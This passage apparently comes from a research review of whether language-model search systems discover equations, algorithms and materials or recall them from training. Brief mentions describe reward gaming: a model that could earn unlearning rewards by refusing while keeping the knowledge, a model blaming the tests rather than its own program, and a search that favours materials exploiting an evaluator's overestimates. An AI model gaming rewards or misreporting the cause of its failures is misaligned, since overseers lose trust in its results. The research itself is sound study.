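Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research*, used OpenEvolve to improve an algorithm that predicts the properties of molecules. After 100 rounds, the score had risen only from 0.791 to 0.797. The best algorithm came from the first generation, the direct edits of the starting algorithm, and none of the 24 candidates from later generations beat it.

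Their own system, DeepEvolve, searches the web for ideas before writing each program, and it reached 0.815 on the same problem. This suggests that the earlier search had stopped producing useful ideas while improvement was still possible. However, this is one run on one problem, and the gain of 0.006 is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, found a similar pattern in a larger experiment, in which an agent wrote algorithms to find the short DNA patterns where proteins attach. The agent had to state a hypothesis, predict the result, test it and explain any difference between the prediction and the result. It produced an algorithm that beat a standard tool, but single answers from the same model were just as good. Seven of ten versions of the agent's procedure failed to beat independent sampling from the model, and the complete procedure did worse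 than sampling while using seven to eight times as many tokens.

The results don't support Smith's general claim that agents of this kind only sample and recombine what training put into the model. The best version in the experiment was still a loop in which the model saw the problem and its last attempt. People have also worked on this DNA problem for more than 30 years, so the model could have learned many good methods for it in training. On the GPU kernel, by contrast, reusing earlier programs led to much faster code than generating 25,600 independent answers.

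### Problem, model and budget

The type of problem explains part of the disagreement. Plain sampling does well when one short program can call a standard optimisation method, as on the Erdős problem. It does badly when each improvement depends on details of a program that already works, as with GPU kernels. This is only a rough guide, because feedback helped far more on the Heilbronn problem than on circle packing, although the two look much alike. Oved and colleagues suggest that good solutions to the Heilbronn problem can be improved for longer, which is hard to know before running the experiment.

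Search usually adds less when the model is stronger, at least on easier problems. Training raised the small model's average on the 26-circle problem by 0.25 and the larger model's by only 0.0006. In the EvoDuet experiments, web search likewise helped the weakest model most on that problem. When Xu and colleagues switched from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Gemini 3 Flash, plain sampling scored 1,843, and all five methods they tried scored within 42 points of each other.

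On harder problems, the search may need a strong model to be worthwhile. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to fill tables with as many 1s as possible without any three rows and three columns having a 1 at all nine crossings. Cheap models could write a good basic program, but further gains required stronger ones.

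The search found tables that match the proven upper limit in three cases where the exact answer had been unknown. For an 11 × 21 table, for example, the maximum is 116. Each case cost less than $30. The search reached the answer in only four of seven cases where it was already known, so the models were evidently not just reproducing published solutions. Bhan and colleagues do not report a comparison with plain sampling, so their results don't show whether the search, though successful, was necessary.

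The budget can also change the ranking. In the study by Oved and colleagues, doubling the number of independent samples from 4,000 to 8,000 improved the circle packing score by 0.00 per cent. Wang and colleagues found that a small database of programs led to faster progress at first, but a larger one did better after about 20,000 programs. An experiment that stops after a few hundred programs may therefore miss most of what a search can add.

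### What an early success says about recall

If a search succeeds early, the model can produce the answer with little or no feedback. But it may have recalled only a method that suits such problems rather than the answer itself, as may also be true of AlphaEvolve's quick guesses. On the Erdős problem, plain sampling beat every published result, so the model can't have copied the finished answer.

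Plain sampling also did about as well as repeated refinement on the ten recent contests in the study by Xu and colleagues. It averaged 75 per cent of the best score that any method reached on each test case, compared with 73 per cent for refinement. The contests took place after the model's stated knowledge cutoff, so the model is unlikely to have seen their solutions. A match between plain sampling and a method that uses feedback is therefore not enough to show memorisation.

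The less likely an early success is without recall, the more strongly it suggests that the model remembered the answer. Suppose a model that remembers the answer succeeds within ten attempts 95 per cent of the time, and a model that doesn't remember it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. An early success then raises the odds that the model remembered the answer by a factor of only about 1.2. If the success rate without recall were 1 per cent, the factor would be 95. A researcher can estimate this rate by giving the model similar problems that have no published answer.

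Even a late success may come from recall. A program or score that enters the prompt after hundreds of rounds may trigger recall of a published method, as the target size may have done in AlphaEvolve's Nikodym experiment. To test for this, a researcher could sample many times from the prompt used just before the breakthrough, then repeat the test with the problem's name and other recognisable details removed. If the breakthrough became much rarer, the model had probably relied on memorised information about that problem.

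## Equations and materials: rediscovery measured on altered and invented targets

In research on scientific equations, symbolic regression is the task of finding a formula that fits a table of measurements. Researchers can alter a known formula or invent one, generate data from it, and test whether a system recovers it. This gives them many problems whose answers a model can't have read, so they can estimate how often it succeeds without recall.

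### How LLM-SR searches for an equation

Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-SR*, applied scored program search to this task. The language model reads a short description of the problem and its variables, together with two earlier programs, and writes an equation as a Python function. It leaves the numerical constants blank. The evaluator fits these constants, at most ten of them, to the data with a standard optimisation method, and the remaining error determines the score:

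score = −(1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where yᵢ is a measured value and ŷᵢ is the equation's prediction. Suppose the data are y = 3, 12 and 27 for x = 1, 2 and 3. If the model writes y = cx, the best constant is about 7.7 and the score is −16.3. If it writes y = cx², the evaluator finds c = 3 and the score is 0, the maximum. The islands and the rule for choosing programs come from FunSearch.

The model therefore only has to find the form of the equation. On one test problem, an invented oscillator, LLM-SR reached a normalised error of 0.0000002, where always predicting the average gives 1. When the model had to supply the constants too, the error was 0.38. Sampling without feedback, with the constants still fitted, gave 0.10, so feedback made a large difference on this problem.

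### Textbook laws on the first attempt

The usual test for symbolic regression was a set of equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*. One problem asks for the combined intensity of two coherent light sources, given their intensities I₁ and I₂ and the phase difference δ. The textbook law is

I = I₁ + I₂ + 2√(I₁I₂) cos δ.

On its first attempt, the language model wrote

a√(I₁I₂) cos δ + bI₁ + cI₂ + d.

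The evaluator only had to set a = 2, b = c = 1 and d = 0. The model chose the form of the equation from the description and the variable names, before any feedback from the data. A perfect score on this problem is therefore almost no evidence that the model can infer a law from measurements.

LLM-SR reached low errors on the Feynman problems within 20 rounds. Shojaee and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Mixtral, one of the two language models they used, had much lower perplexity on the Feynman equations than on equations the team had designed. Neither result proves memorisation, because textbook laws are also simpler than most invented ones, and predictable text can look memorised, as Cooper and colleagues found with Wikipedia passages. But recall could explain all of these successes, so they are weak evidence of discovery.

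The team therefore made four new problems: two invented oscillators, a modified model of bacterial growth, and real measurements of an aluminium alloy under stress. With the better of its two language models, LLM-SR had a lower error on each problem than any of the six methods that didn't use a language model. But four problems are too few to measure a success rate.

### Altering an equation

Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, built a larger test of 239 problems. In 111 of them, the target is a Feynman equation solved for a different variable. The energy of a driven oscillator, for example, is

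E = ¼m(ω² + ω₀²)x²,

where m is the mass, ω and ω₀ are two frequencies and x is the amplitude. The altered problem asks for the mass:

m = 4E/((ω² + ω₀²)x²).

Suppose E = 20, ω = 3, ω₀ = 1 and x = 2, so the mass is 80/40 = 2. A model might start from the more familiar formula for a simple oscillator, E = ½mω²x², and propose m = cE/(ω²x²). The evaluator can fit this row of data by setting c = 3.6. But in another row with ω₀ = 3 and the same E, ω and x, the true mass is 1.11 and the proposal still gives 2. No single value of c fits both rows, which shows that the formula is missing something. A model that has memorised the exact law for the driven oscillator doesn't need this feedback, because it can derive the answer in one line of algebra.

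The researchers generated 471 altered equations from 100 originals. They removed 53 that their software could not solve and 307 that were much more complex than the original set. They also aimed to exclude any that Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, could solve without data, but in the main experiments the same model still solved about four of the remaining 111 that way, and GPT-4o-mini solved eight.

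### Inventing an equation

The other 128 targets describe chemical reactions, population growth, oscillators and materials under stress. GPT-4o listed common terms for each subject and then invented new ones. The researchers combined terms of both kinds, kept the equations that a numerical solver could handle and GPT-4o considered new, and had two experts check that they were plausible. One result is

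dA/dt = −kA + w cos(log(A + 1)),

where A is the concentration of a substance and k and w are constants. The first term is the standard rule for a substance that disappears in proportion to its concentration, and the second is invented.

Each invented problem has 5,000 data points. For the three subjects that change over time, the researchers held back the data from the last tenth of the period to test whether an equation still works outside the range used to find it.

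### When two equations match

An equation can fit the data without being the right one, so Shojaee and colleagues scored fit and form separately. An equation passed on fit if every prediction on the test data was within 10 per cent of the true value. GPT-4o assessed form by judging whether the proposed equation was mathematically equivalent to the true one after the constants in both were replaced with placeholders. It agreed with human judges on 123 of 130 problems.

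Each method could call its language model up to 1,000 times per problem. The table gives the percentage of equations with the right form, and each entry is the result from the best of three language models.

| Method | Altered | Chemistry | Biology | Physics | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without data | 7.2 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| SGA | 9.9 | 0 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 0 |
| LaSR | 12.6 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 9.9 | 28.1 |
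| LLM-SR | 31.5 | 11.1 | 25.3 | 9.9 | 20.2 |
| PySR, without a language model | 8.1 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |

PySR evolves formulas by changing them at random. LaSR extends PySR with a language model that describes what the good formulas have in common. SGA combines a language model with physical simulations.

The methods ranked very differently on fitting the data and on finding the right form of equation. PySR fitted 57 per cent of the altered equations, compared with 40 per cent for LLM-SR, but found the right form for only 8 per cent. On the materials problems, LLM-SR fitted 88 per cent and found the right form for 20 per cent. A formula can fit the data without having the right form because many formulas give nearly the same numbers over a limited range.

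Shojaee and colleagues found that methods using language models did much worse on the altered equations than on the original Feynman equations, even when they compared equations of equal complexity, including the simplest ones. This is good evidence that familiarity with the original equations had raised the scores on them, but it may not explain the whole gap. Solving for another variable often introduces divisions and square roots, which could make an equation harder for any method to find. Running PySR, which has no textbook knowledge, on both sets would show how much harder the altered equations are, but the published comparison includes only methods that use a language model.

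### New equations made of familiar parts

The model may still know all the parts of an invented equation. In *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested how far familiar parts alone can go. For each problem, they made a fixed list of 10 to 60 terms, such as powers, sines, exponentials and simple products, without using the problem's description. Their program starts with a linear equation and adds up to five terms, each time trying every term on the list and keeping the one that reduces the error most.

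This program, which uses no language model, got predictions within 1 per cent on 77.7 per cent of the invented problems. This measure ignores up to 5 per cent of the test points. The best published result found for a system with a language model was 63.6 per cent, from *SR-Scientist* (2025), which describes an agent that analyses the data and tests its own equations. The program also found the right form more often, at 19.8 per cent compared with 7.8. The methods had different budgets, so the comparison was not fair. The invented equations are also mostly sums of a few terms, which suits a program that adds one term at a time.

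Yao and colleagues then compared sources of terms under the same conditions:

| Source of terms | Problems solved to within 1 per cent |
|---|---|
| Fixed list | 77.7 |
| Language model | 49.8 |
| Language model, with variable names and subject hidden | 41.1 |
| Fixed list and language model | 77.3 |
| Polynomials only | 27.5 |
| Polynomials and language model | 58.1 |

The model's suggestions helped a great deal when the list lacked the right kinds of term, but didn't help when the list was complete. Hiding the scientific context lowered the model's score by about nine percentage points. The complete equations were new, so the model couldn't have memorised them, and the drop probably reflects the value of knowing which terms are common in each science. A high score on these problems therefore shows that a system can combine known building blocks into an unseen equation, but not that it needed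 the language model to do so.

### Scores in 2026

The best numerical scores have since risen well above that of the fixed list. *L2G-SR* (2026), which used a small language model, reports fitting about 86 per cent of the invented equations to within 1 per cent: 68 per cent in biology, 85 per cent in chemistry, 89 per cent in physics and all of those in materials. It scored only 44 per cent on the altered equations. Not every recent system beats the fixed list. In *Learning to Design SR Solvers*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) automatically improved the instructions and workflow of an equation-finding agent, which then fitted at most 65 per cent of the invented equations to within 1 per cent.

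Scores for finding the right form of an equation are still low. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) found single-digit percentages for all the methods it compared. *EvoMO-SR* (2026) concludes that a better fit does not necessarily make recovering the true equation more likely.

Scores for recovering an equation's form are hard to compare across papers because the judges differ. Yao and colleagues counted a match only if a language model output yes ten times out of ten. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* also had to guard against a judge that changed the constants in the true equation. If the judge sets w to zero in the chemistry example, the invented term disappears and −kA alone looks correct.

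The best result on altered equations is from *AutoSR* (2026), which recovered an equivalent equation in all six cases tried, taking 6 to 16 minutes each. The six were selected from the 111, so they don't give a success rate for the whole set.

### Recognisable, unnatural and published

Unlike unlearning, altering the target does not try to remove the model's knowledge. The model may therefore still recognise the original, as with the puzzles that Tao's team disguised for AlphaEvolve. The altered problems keep the scientific description and the meanings of the variables, and *A-SR* (2026) warns that they can also keep recognisable pieces of algebra.

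A weakness of the invented equations is that nature may contain nothing like them. In the chemistry example, dA/dt = w when A is zero, so the substance would appear at a steady rate even when none is present. An inflow could explain that, but there is no obvious chemical reason for the cosine of a logarithm. Scientific knowledge may help less on such problems than on real ones, so a low score could understate how well a model would do with real data. A score could also overstate it, because a language model invented the terms and similar models may be inclined to propose them.

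The invented equations are also fairly similar to one another. *SURFACEBENCH* (2025) criticises them as variations on a limited set of formula families, and the published list supports this. Of the 36 chemistry equations, 35 contain one of seven invented terms, and one of those terms, sin(log(A + 1)), appears in eight.

This makes publication a bigger problem. The benchmark paper published the equations in April 2025, so newer models may have trained on them, and a model that learned only the seven terms would have a large advantage in chemistry. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) argues that even restricted test sets can leak into training data indirectly. The low scores for form suggest that models are not yet reproducing these equations from memory. Researchers could generate new equations for each test, but they would need new kinds of term, not just new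 combinations. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls for tests on genuinely novel systems, where no one could have already written down the answer.

### Materials that are already in a database

When the task is to find a new material, there is no hidden answer to recover, but researchers can check whether each proposal is already known. Abhyankar, Kabra and colleagues (2025), in *LLEMA*, did this with the Materials Project, a large public database. Their system, LLEMA, follows the usual cycle, except that the language model writes descriptions of crystals instead of programs:

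1. The model proposes crystals that should meet certain requirements. A semiconductor might need a band gap, the energy required to free an electron, of at least 2.5 electronvolts.
2. The evaluator looks up each crystal's properties in the Materials Project. If they are missing, a machine-learning model predicts them.
3. Each property gets a score between −1 and 1. For a minimum requirement L, this is (value − L)/max(|L|, 1), cut off at those limits. A band gap of 3.5 scores 0.4, and one of 2.0 scores −0.2.
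4. The next prompt includes successful and failed proposals, and chemical rules such as replacing an element with another from the same group of the periodic table.

Abhyankar and colleagues compared the full system with simpler versions on four tasks:

| Version | Proposals already in the database (%) | Proposals that met the requirements (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request to the model | 95.3 | 4.4 |
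| With feedback from earlier proposals | 58.3 | 15.1 |
| With general mutation and recombination | 25.3 | 29.8 |
| Full system, with chemical rules | 16.6 | 30.2 |

For one task, finding insulators that can store a lot of charge, nearly all the materials from direct requests were in the database.

The study calls this overlap the memorisation rate, but a model could produce some of the matching compounds from general chemical knowledge, because any large database contains many simple, stable ones. Still, an overlap of 95 per cent makes it likely that the model was mostly naming materials in its training data.

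Low overlap is weaker evidence of discovery. Replacing one element in a known compound can be enough to produce a material that isn't in the database, and a material missing from the database may be described elsewhere. One of LLEMA's highlighted candidates, Hf₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₂, belongs to a family of hafnium–zirconium oxides that researchers had already studied for the same purpose, as Abhyankar and colleagues acknowledge.

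Of LLEMA's proposals, 30.2 per cent met the requirements and only 16.6 per cent were in the database, so at least 13.6 per cent were both absent from the database and successful according to the evaluator. With feedback alone, all the successes could have been known materials.

But for materials outside the database, the evaluator relies on predictions from machine-learning models. Without these models, the success rate on the semiconductor task fell below 5 per cent. Their predictions tend to be less reliable for unfamiliar materials, and a search that rewards high scores may favour materials whose properties the models overestimate, much as it favours programs that exploit a faulty evaluator. The study includes no laboratory tests, so nobody yet knows how many of the new materials can be made or would have the predicted properties.

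## Reinventing known algorithms after the knowledge is removed

Unlearning tries to remove a model's knowledge of a result, whereas altering an equation leaves the model's knowledge of the original in place. Researchers train the model further so that it stops recalling the result, then test whether it can work the result out. In 2025, Yang proposed this as a test of discovery. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues tried a version of it on 20 well-known algorithms, and their models never recovered nine of them without hints.

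### Deciding what to remove

Yang's test has three stages. Researchers first list the target result and everything that leads directly to it, a set Yang calls the forget-closure. They then make the model unlearn that set. Finally, they give the model a permitted set of axioms and tools and ask it to derive the result, which a proof checker or hidden tests can verify.

Listing everything the model must forget is hard. One of Yang's examples is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm (KMP), which finds a word in a long text. When a match fails partway through, KMP uses repeated patterns within the word, stored in a table called the prefix function, to decide how far it can skip ahead. Yang suggests making a model forget KMP and then having it derive a fast method, for example by reasoning about prefix functions. But the prefix function is most of the algorithm, so a model that still knows it has little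 left to invent.

Dijkstra's algorithm raises a similar problem. It finds the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others. At each step it takes the unvisited point closest to the start and checks whether going through that point shortens the routes to its neighbours. Prim's algorithm, which finds the set of links with the smallest total length that connects a whole network, has almost the same loop, except mainly that it takes the point with the shortest single link to those already connected. A model that remembers Prim's algorithm can get Dijkstra's by changing about one line. However, Prim published in 1957 and Dijkstra in 1959, so removing both would deprive the model of something a human inventor could have known.

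Unlearned knowledge can also come back, and Yang cites studies in which models reconstructed deleted facts from related ones or recovered them after a little further training. The proposal therefore includes three checks: asking the model about the result in different words, looking for traces of it in the model's internal activations, and briefly training the model further to see whether the knowledge returns.

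### How the models unlearned an algorithm

Zhao and colleagues used two versions of Qwen3-4B, called Thinking and Instruct, and the larger Gemma-4-12B. The names give the number of parameters in billions. They made a separate copy of each model for each algorithm, so each copy had to forget only one. The training had two phases:

1. The model trained on about 3,000 examples in which it appeared not to know the algorithm. To create them, the researchers replaced the algorithm's name in a question with a random string, recorded the model's puzzled reply, and put the real name back.
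2. The model then went through reinforcement learning on 40 to 60 questions. Some named the algorithm and asked about it, while others described a problem and asked how to solve it. A second language model judged each answer. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm, and 0 otherwise.

The second phase used GRPO, the training method in ThetaEvolve, which favours above-average answers. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and answer j gets the weight

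Aⱼ = (rⱼ − r̄)/σ,

where rⱼ is its reward, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. If four answers earn 1 and twelve earn 0, the successful ones get a weight of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. If every answer reveals the algorithm, all the rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing, which is why the first phase was necessary.

A model could earn rewards by learning to start every answer with a refusal, while keeping the knowledge. To prevent this, the researchers made each answer begin with words such as "Okay, I remember it:". They also mixed in about 20,000 ordinary mathematics and programming examples to preserve the model's other skills.

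### The recovery test

Each altered model then received a programming task that called for the forgotten algorithm. It was told how fast the program had to be and asked for a new approach. The model could run code and make up to 20 attempts. After a failed attempt, another copy of the same altered model, instructed not to give the solution, explained what had gone wrong.

The researchers tested the models with three levels of help: no hint, a general hint and step-by-step instructions. The general hint for Dijkstra's algorithm already describes the main idea, which is to keep selecting the unvisited point closest to the start. They ran 128 trials for every combination of model, algorithm and hint level, spread over eight versions of the task.

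To set the time limits, the researchers ran a standard implementation of each algorithm eight times on every test case. They took the average time on the slowest case and added a tenth of a second. The limits excluded most slower methods, but a program could still pass without being correct on every input, so they also read every program that passed.

One program they rejected was for the Boyer–Moore majority vote, which finds the item that makes up more than half of a list. The standard method keeps a candidate and a counter. The counter goes up when the next item matches the candidate and down when it doesn't, and at zero the next item becomes the candidate. Gemma instead wrote a program that chose up to 64 positions and checked whether the item at each one was the majority. Truly random positions would almost always work, but the program chose the same ones for every list of a given length,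 so someone could design a list that defeated it. The idea is quite inventive, but the program didn't meet the requirement to work on every list.

### Nine algorithms never recovered

Unlearning greatly reduced success without hints, and step-by-step instructions restored most of it. These are the average percentages of successful trials over the 20 algorithms:

| Model | Original, no hint | Unlearned, no hint | Unlearned, general hint | Unlearned, step by step |
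|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7 | 30.1 | 38.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0 | 6.6 | 13.3 | 46.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3 | 35.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 |

The models did best on algorithms with simple ideas. Zhao and colleagues used difficulty ratings from Luogu, a programming practice site, for 18 of the algorithms. At least one model recovered 11 of the 12 easier ones without hints, but no model recovered any of the six harder ones. The exception among the easier ones was the majority vote, which takes only a few lines of code but depends on an unusual idea.

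Dijkstra's algorithm was among those recovered most often. After unlearning, Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded in 56 per cent of trials, the Instruct version in 9 per cent and Gemma in 88 per cent. Gemma had succeeded in only 52 per cent before unlearning, possibly because a model that has memorised the algorithm tends to write the usual textbook version, which can be too slow for the dense networks in this task.

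After unlearning, no model recovered Strassen's method for multiplying matrices with seven products instead of eight. Neither of the original Qwen models could write it without hints, so only Gemma's failure is evidence about the effect of unlearning. Gemma's success rate fell from 61 per cent before unlearning to zero. The prompt contained a strong clue, since it asked for a running time of n^(log₂ 7), where 7 is the number of products. AlphaTensor, which learned from no text, found a seven-product method by search.

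The altered Gemma succeeded on Strassen's method in 88 per cent of trials when given step-by-step instructions. Those instructions include all seven products and the sums that combine them, so this result measures how well the model turns formulas into code.

Feedback from the second copy of the model raised the success rate but not the number of algorithms recovered. Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded in 20.5 per cent of trials without feedback and 30.1 per cent with it. Using a stronger model as the critic raised this to 36.6 per cent. Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered ten algorithms in each of the three cases. Without feedback, its answers became shorter after repeated failures, and it sometimes attributed the failures to the tests instead of its program.

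### Blocking only the name

In the same study, success fell by 19 to 39 per cent when models could not write an algorithm's name. The researchers left the models' knowledge intact and set the probability of certain tokens to zero at each step. Choosing which tokens to block took several rounds, because a model that could no longer write "Dijkstra" switched to misspellings such as "Dijsktra". For one model, the final list for Dijkstra's algorithm had 42 tokens, including the beginnings of related algorithms' names.

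The effect was smallest for the two largest models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, whose success rates fell by about a fifth. For the Stoer–Wagner algorithm, which finds the links with the smallest total weight whose removal splits a network in two, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's success rate fell from 70 per cent to zero and Gemma-4-12B's from 93 per cent to zero. In one example, Qwen considered only cuts that separate a single point from the rest. The models' parameters had not changed, so a success rate of zero does not show that a model has lost the knowledge.

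These models apparently often solve such tasks by naming a known algorithm and then writing it out. But the blocked tokens also appear in ordinary reasoning, and blocking them lowered scores by an average of 3.7 percentage points on a general programming test and 6.0 on a mathematics test. This wider effect may account for a small part of the fall on such tasks.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a similar effect when the names in a question are replaced. A model with 20 billion parameters had to choose which of two theories reinterpreted the evidence in five episodes, including Einstein's relativity. It was right in 87 per cent of trials with the real names and 48 per cent with replacements, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The paper concludes that the model seemed to be recalling the answers. However, two of the episodes were constructed for the test,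 and names raised the score on those from 25 to 83 per cent. The model can't have read accounts of those two, so names must also help in other ways.

### Do the results limit what a model could invent?

Zhao and colleagues treat the success rate after unlearning as an approximate upper bound on a model's ability to invent the algorithm. They argue that unlearning probably leaves some knowledge behind, which can only help, so a model that had never seen the algorithm should do no better. The argument fails if unlearning also damages abilities that the model needs for the task.

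To check for leftover knowledge, the researchers asked each altered model about 50 questions on its algorithm. On average, 90 to 96 per cent of the answers revealed none. For all three models, the figure was lowest on Dijkstra's algorithm, at 72 to 82 per cent, so some of the successes on it probably came from memory. One published run supports this. After failing with other methods, the model wrote that it could meet the time limit by scanning all the points instead of using a heap, a data structure that gives quick access to the smallest item. The textbook version of Dijkstra's algorithm uses a heap, and the model seems to have remembered it.

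Testing a model with questions can fail to detect knowledge that remains in the model but no longer appears in its answers. Zhao and colleagues do not report the other two checks in Yang's proposal, which examine internal activations and the effect of brief retraining. They also did not remove knowledge of related algorithms, so a model that had unlearned Dijkstra's algorithm could still use Prim's.

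The evidence that unlearning damaged the models' broader abilities is mixed. On AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, the original Gemma scored 82 per cent. The copies that had unlearned one of the nine unrecovered algorithms averaged 64 per cent, and the other eleven averaged 72 per cent. The Gemma copies that failed to recover their algorithm were therefore also weaker at mathematics on average, so their failures are harder to interpret. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which failed on the same nine algorithms and on Prim's, shows no such pattern. Its copies averaged about 77 per cent in both groups, compared with 81 per cent for the original.

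The hints provide a more direct check, because a model that can follow instructions for an algorithm still has the skills to program it. These are the percentages of successful trials for Qwen3-4B-Thinking:

| Algorithm | Original, no hint | Unlearned, no hint | Original, step by step | Unlearned, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 96.1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform | 76.6 | 0 | 96.1 | 100 |
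| Pollard's rho | 75.0 | 0 | 63.3 | 75.0 |
| Stoer–Wagner | 69.5 | 0 | 75.8 | 22.7 |
| Hierholzer | 42.2 | 0 | 50.0 | 4.7 |

The first three rows are the best evidence that the model lacked only the idea. The inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform undoes a rearrangement of text used in file compression, and Pollard's rho finds factors of large numbers. In both cases, the altered model could write the program when given instructions but never devised the method on its own. With Stoer–Wagner and Hierholzer's algorithm, which finds a route that uses every link in a network once, it often failed even with full instructions that the original model could follow. Unlearning had apparently damaged something besides recall, so these two zeros are much weaker evidence about the model's ability to invent algorithms.

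The training may also have discouraged invention directly. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the researchers told the judge to withhold the reward from any answer that correctly described the central steps, even one "presented as a fresh derivation". They kept programming tasks out of this phase to limit the effect. But in one failed run, the model considered the right idea, processing the points in order of current distance, and rejected it as belonging to Prim's algorithm. It then kept submitting a slower method until its 20 attempts ran out.

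With no successes in 128 trials, the true success rate is probably below about 2.3 per cent for that altered copy of the model and that prompt. The researchers made only one copy for each pair of model and algorithm, so another training run might give a different result. The trials shared no information, and each allowed at most 20 attempts. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use thousands or millions of programs, with scores that reward partial progress, so the experiment does not rule out that such a search could succeed with the same model.

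Results from models with 4 to 12 billion parameters do not establish the broader conclusion that current systems have limited ability to invent foundational algorithms. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to larger models. Much stronger models have since contributed to major discoveries in mathematics. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) mention two in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*: a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about when polynomial maps can be reversed, and a solution to the fluid-flow equations that breaks down in finite time.

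### Testing on work published after the cut-off

Testing a model on research published after its knowledge cut-off, the date its training text ends, avoids the need to remove anything. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,214 papers from ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. A language model turned each abstract into a description of the problem without the solution. Another model, with no access to the web, proposed a solution and revised it in response to criticism. A third model judged whether the proposal was workable and whether it matched the published one.

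The best model produced a successful proposal for 70 to 79 per cent of the problems, but matched the published solution for only 14 to 19 per cent. In one match, two models independently proposed extending a type of memory network to hyperbolic space, as the paper had done. The models missed ideas borrowed from distant fields. For example, one paper had sped up AI agents by adapting a technique from computer processors, which start on likely next steps before it is clear whether they will be needed, but the models suggested only routine optimisations.

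Mishra and colleagues take the many successes and few matches as evidence of real problem-solving. The low match rate shows that the models were not simply reproducing these papers, but a successful proposal could still be a standard method from older papers applied to a new problem. Nobody implemented the proposals, so "success" means only that a language model judged them convincing.

The team also had 20 researchers compare the model's proposals with published solutions to problems from ICLR 2026. Excluding ties, the researchers preferred the model's proposal 74 per cent of the time on solving the problem and 65 per cent on originality. They found no clear difference in feasibility. They often disagreed with one another, and an untested proposal can look better than a method that had to work in practice.

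A cut-off also doesn't guarantee that a model has not seen a paper published later. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 2025 papers may have been online before the models' cut-offs, one of which was June 2024. *IdeaScientist* (2026) describes a simple check in which researchers gave five models the titles of ten later papers and asked what the papers contained. The researchers found no reliable recall, but they point out that this does not prove the models knew nothing about the papers.

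Comparing a model's results on material from before and after its training cut-off gives some idea of how much memory helps. *InquiTree* (2026) tested research agents on problems from 30 papers and found that they did worse on problems from papers published after the cut-off. Those papers might simply be harder. Running newer models on the same papers would help to separate the effect of memory from that of difficulty.

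Uzunoglu and colleagues used a stricter measure of success. They trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties, or changes to DNA with given effects, and counted only exact matches with results published after the cut-off. Models made more of these discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared exactly once. The statistical explanation is that if many facts in a sample appear only once, the sample probably missed many more, and a well-calibrated model gives some probability to statements it has never seen.

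If sampling errors are small, the probability that the model gives to true new statements is at most

β(μ + ε),

where μ is the number of facts seen once divided by the number of training documents, and ε is the model's calibration error. β is the highest probability that any plausible new candidate is true. With μ = 0.2, β = 0.5 and no calibration error, at most 10 per cent of the model's output could be discoveries on average. The theory also implies that a model that makes discoveries will produce false statements along with them.

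### Models trained only on old text

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and testing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. Such a model needs no unlearning, so it avoids the risk that unlearning will damage the model or leave some of the knowledge behind. Several groups have built models of this kind, but none has reproduced a major discovery.

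The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and showed it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. According to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, the model once proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it failed most of the time, and seemed to imitate the language of old physics texts without understanding how the phenomena were related. Even the partial success needs some caution because the standard version included some text from after 1900, according to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, one of Hla's models.

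The largest of these models described in the spring of 2026 was talkie, with 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They tested whether models trained on such text could learn to program, which no one in 1930 could have written about. The models saw a few example Python functions and had 100 tries at each new problem. They solved a few, but every correct answer was a single line or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

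This is weak programming, but it is unusually good evidence against memorisation because there was no Python to memorise. Larger models also did better. However, the same model had some later knowledge: it could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and it knew about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such knowledge can get into the training data because old books can contain modern introductions or footnotes, and archives sometimes record the wrong date. Levine and colleagues also used current Claude models to train talkie for conversation, which may have passed on modern habits.

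Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more precautions with TypewriterLM, a model with 7 billion parameters. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from the training text. When they trained the model to answer questions, they used only answers whose words came from a passage written before 1914, apart from basic words such as "the". To test the cut-off, they measured how well the model predicted the wording of descriptions of 2,344 historical events. It did worse on events after 1913 than on earlier ones, while a modern model's results varied much less with the date of the event.

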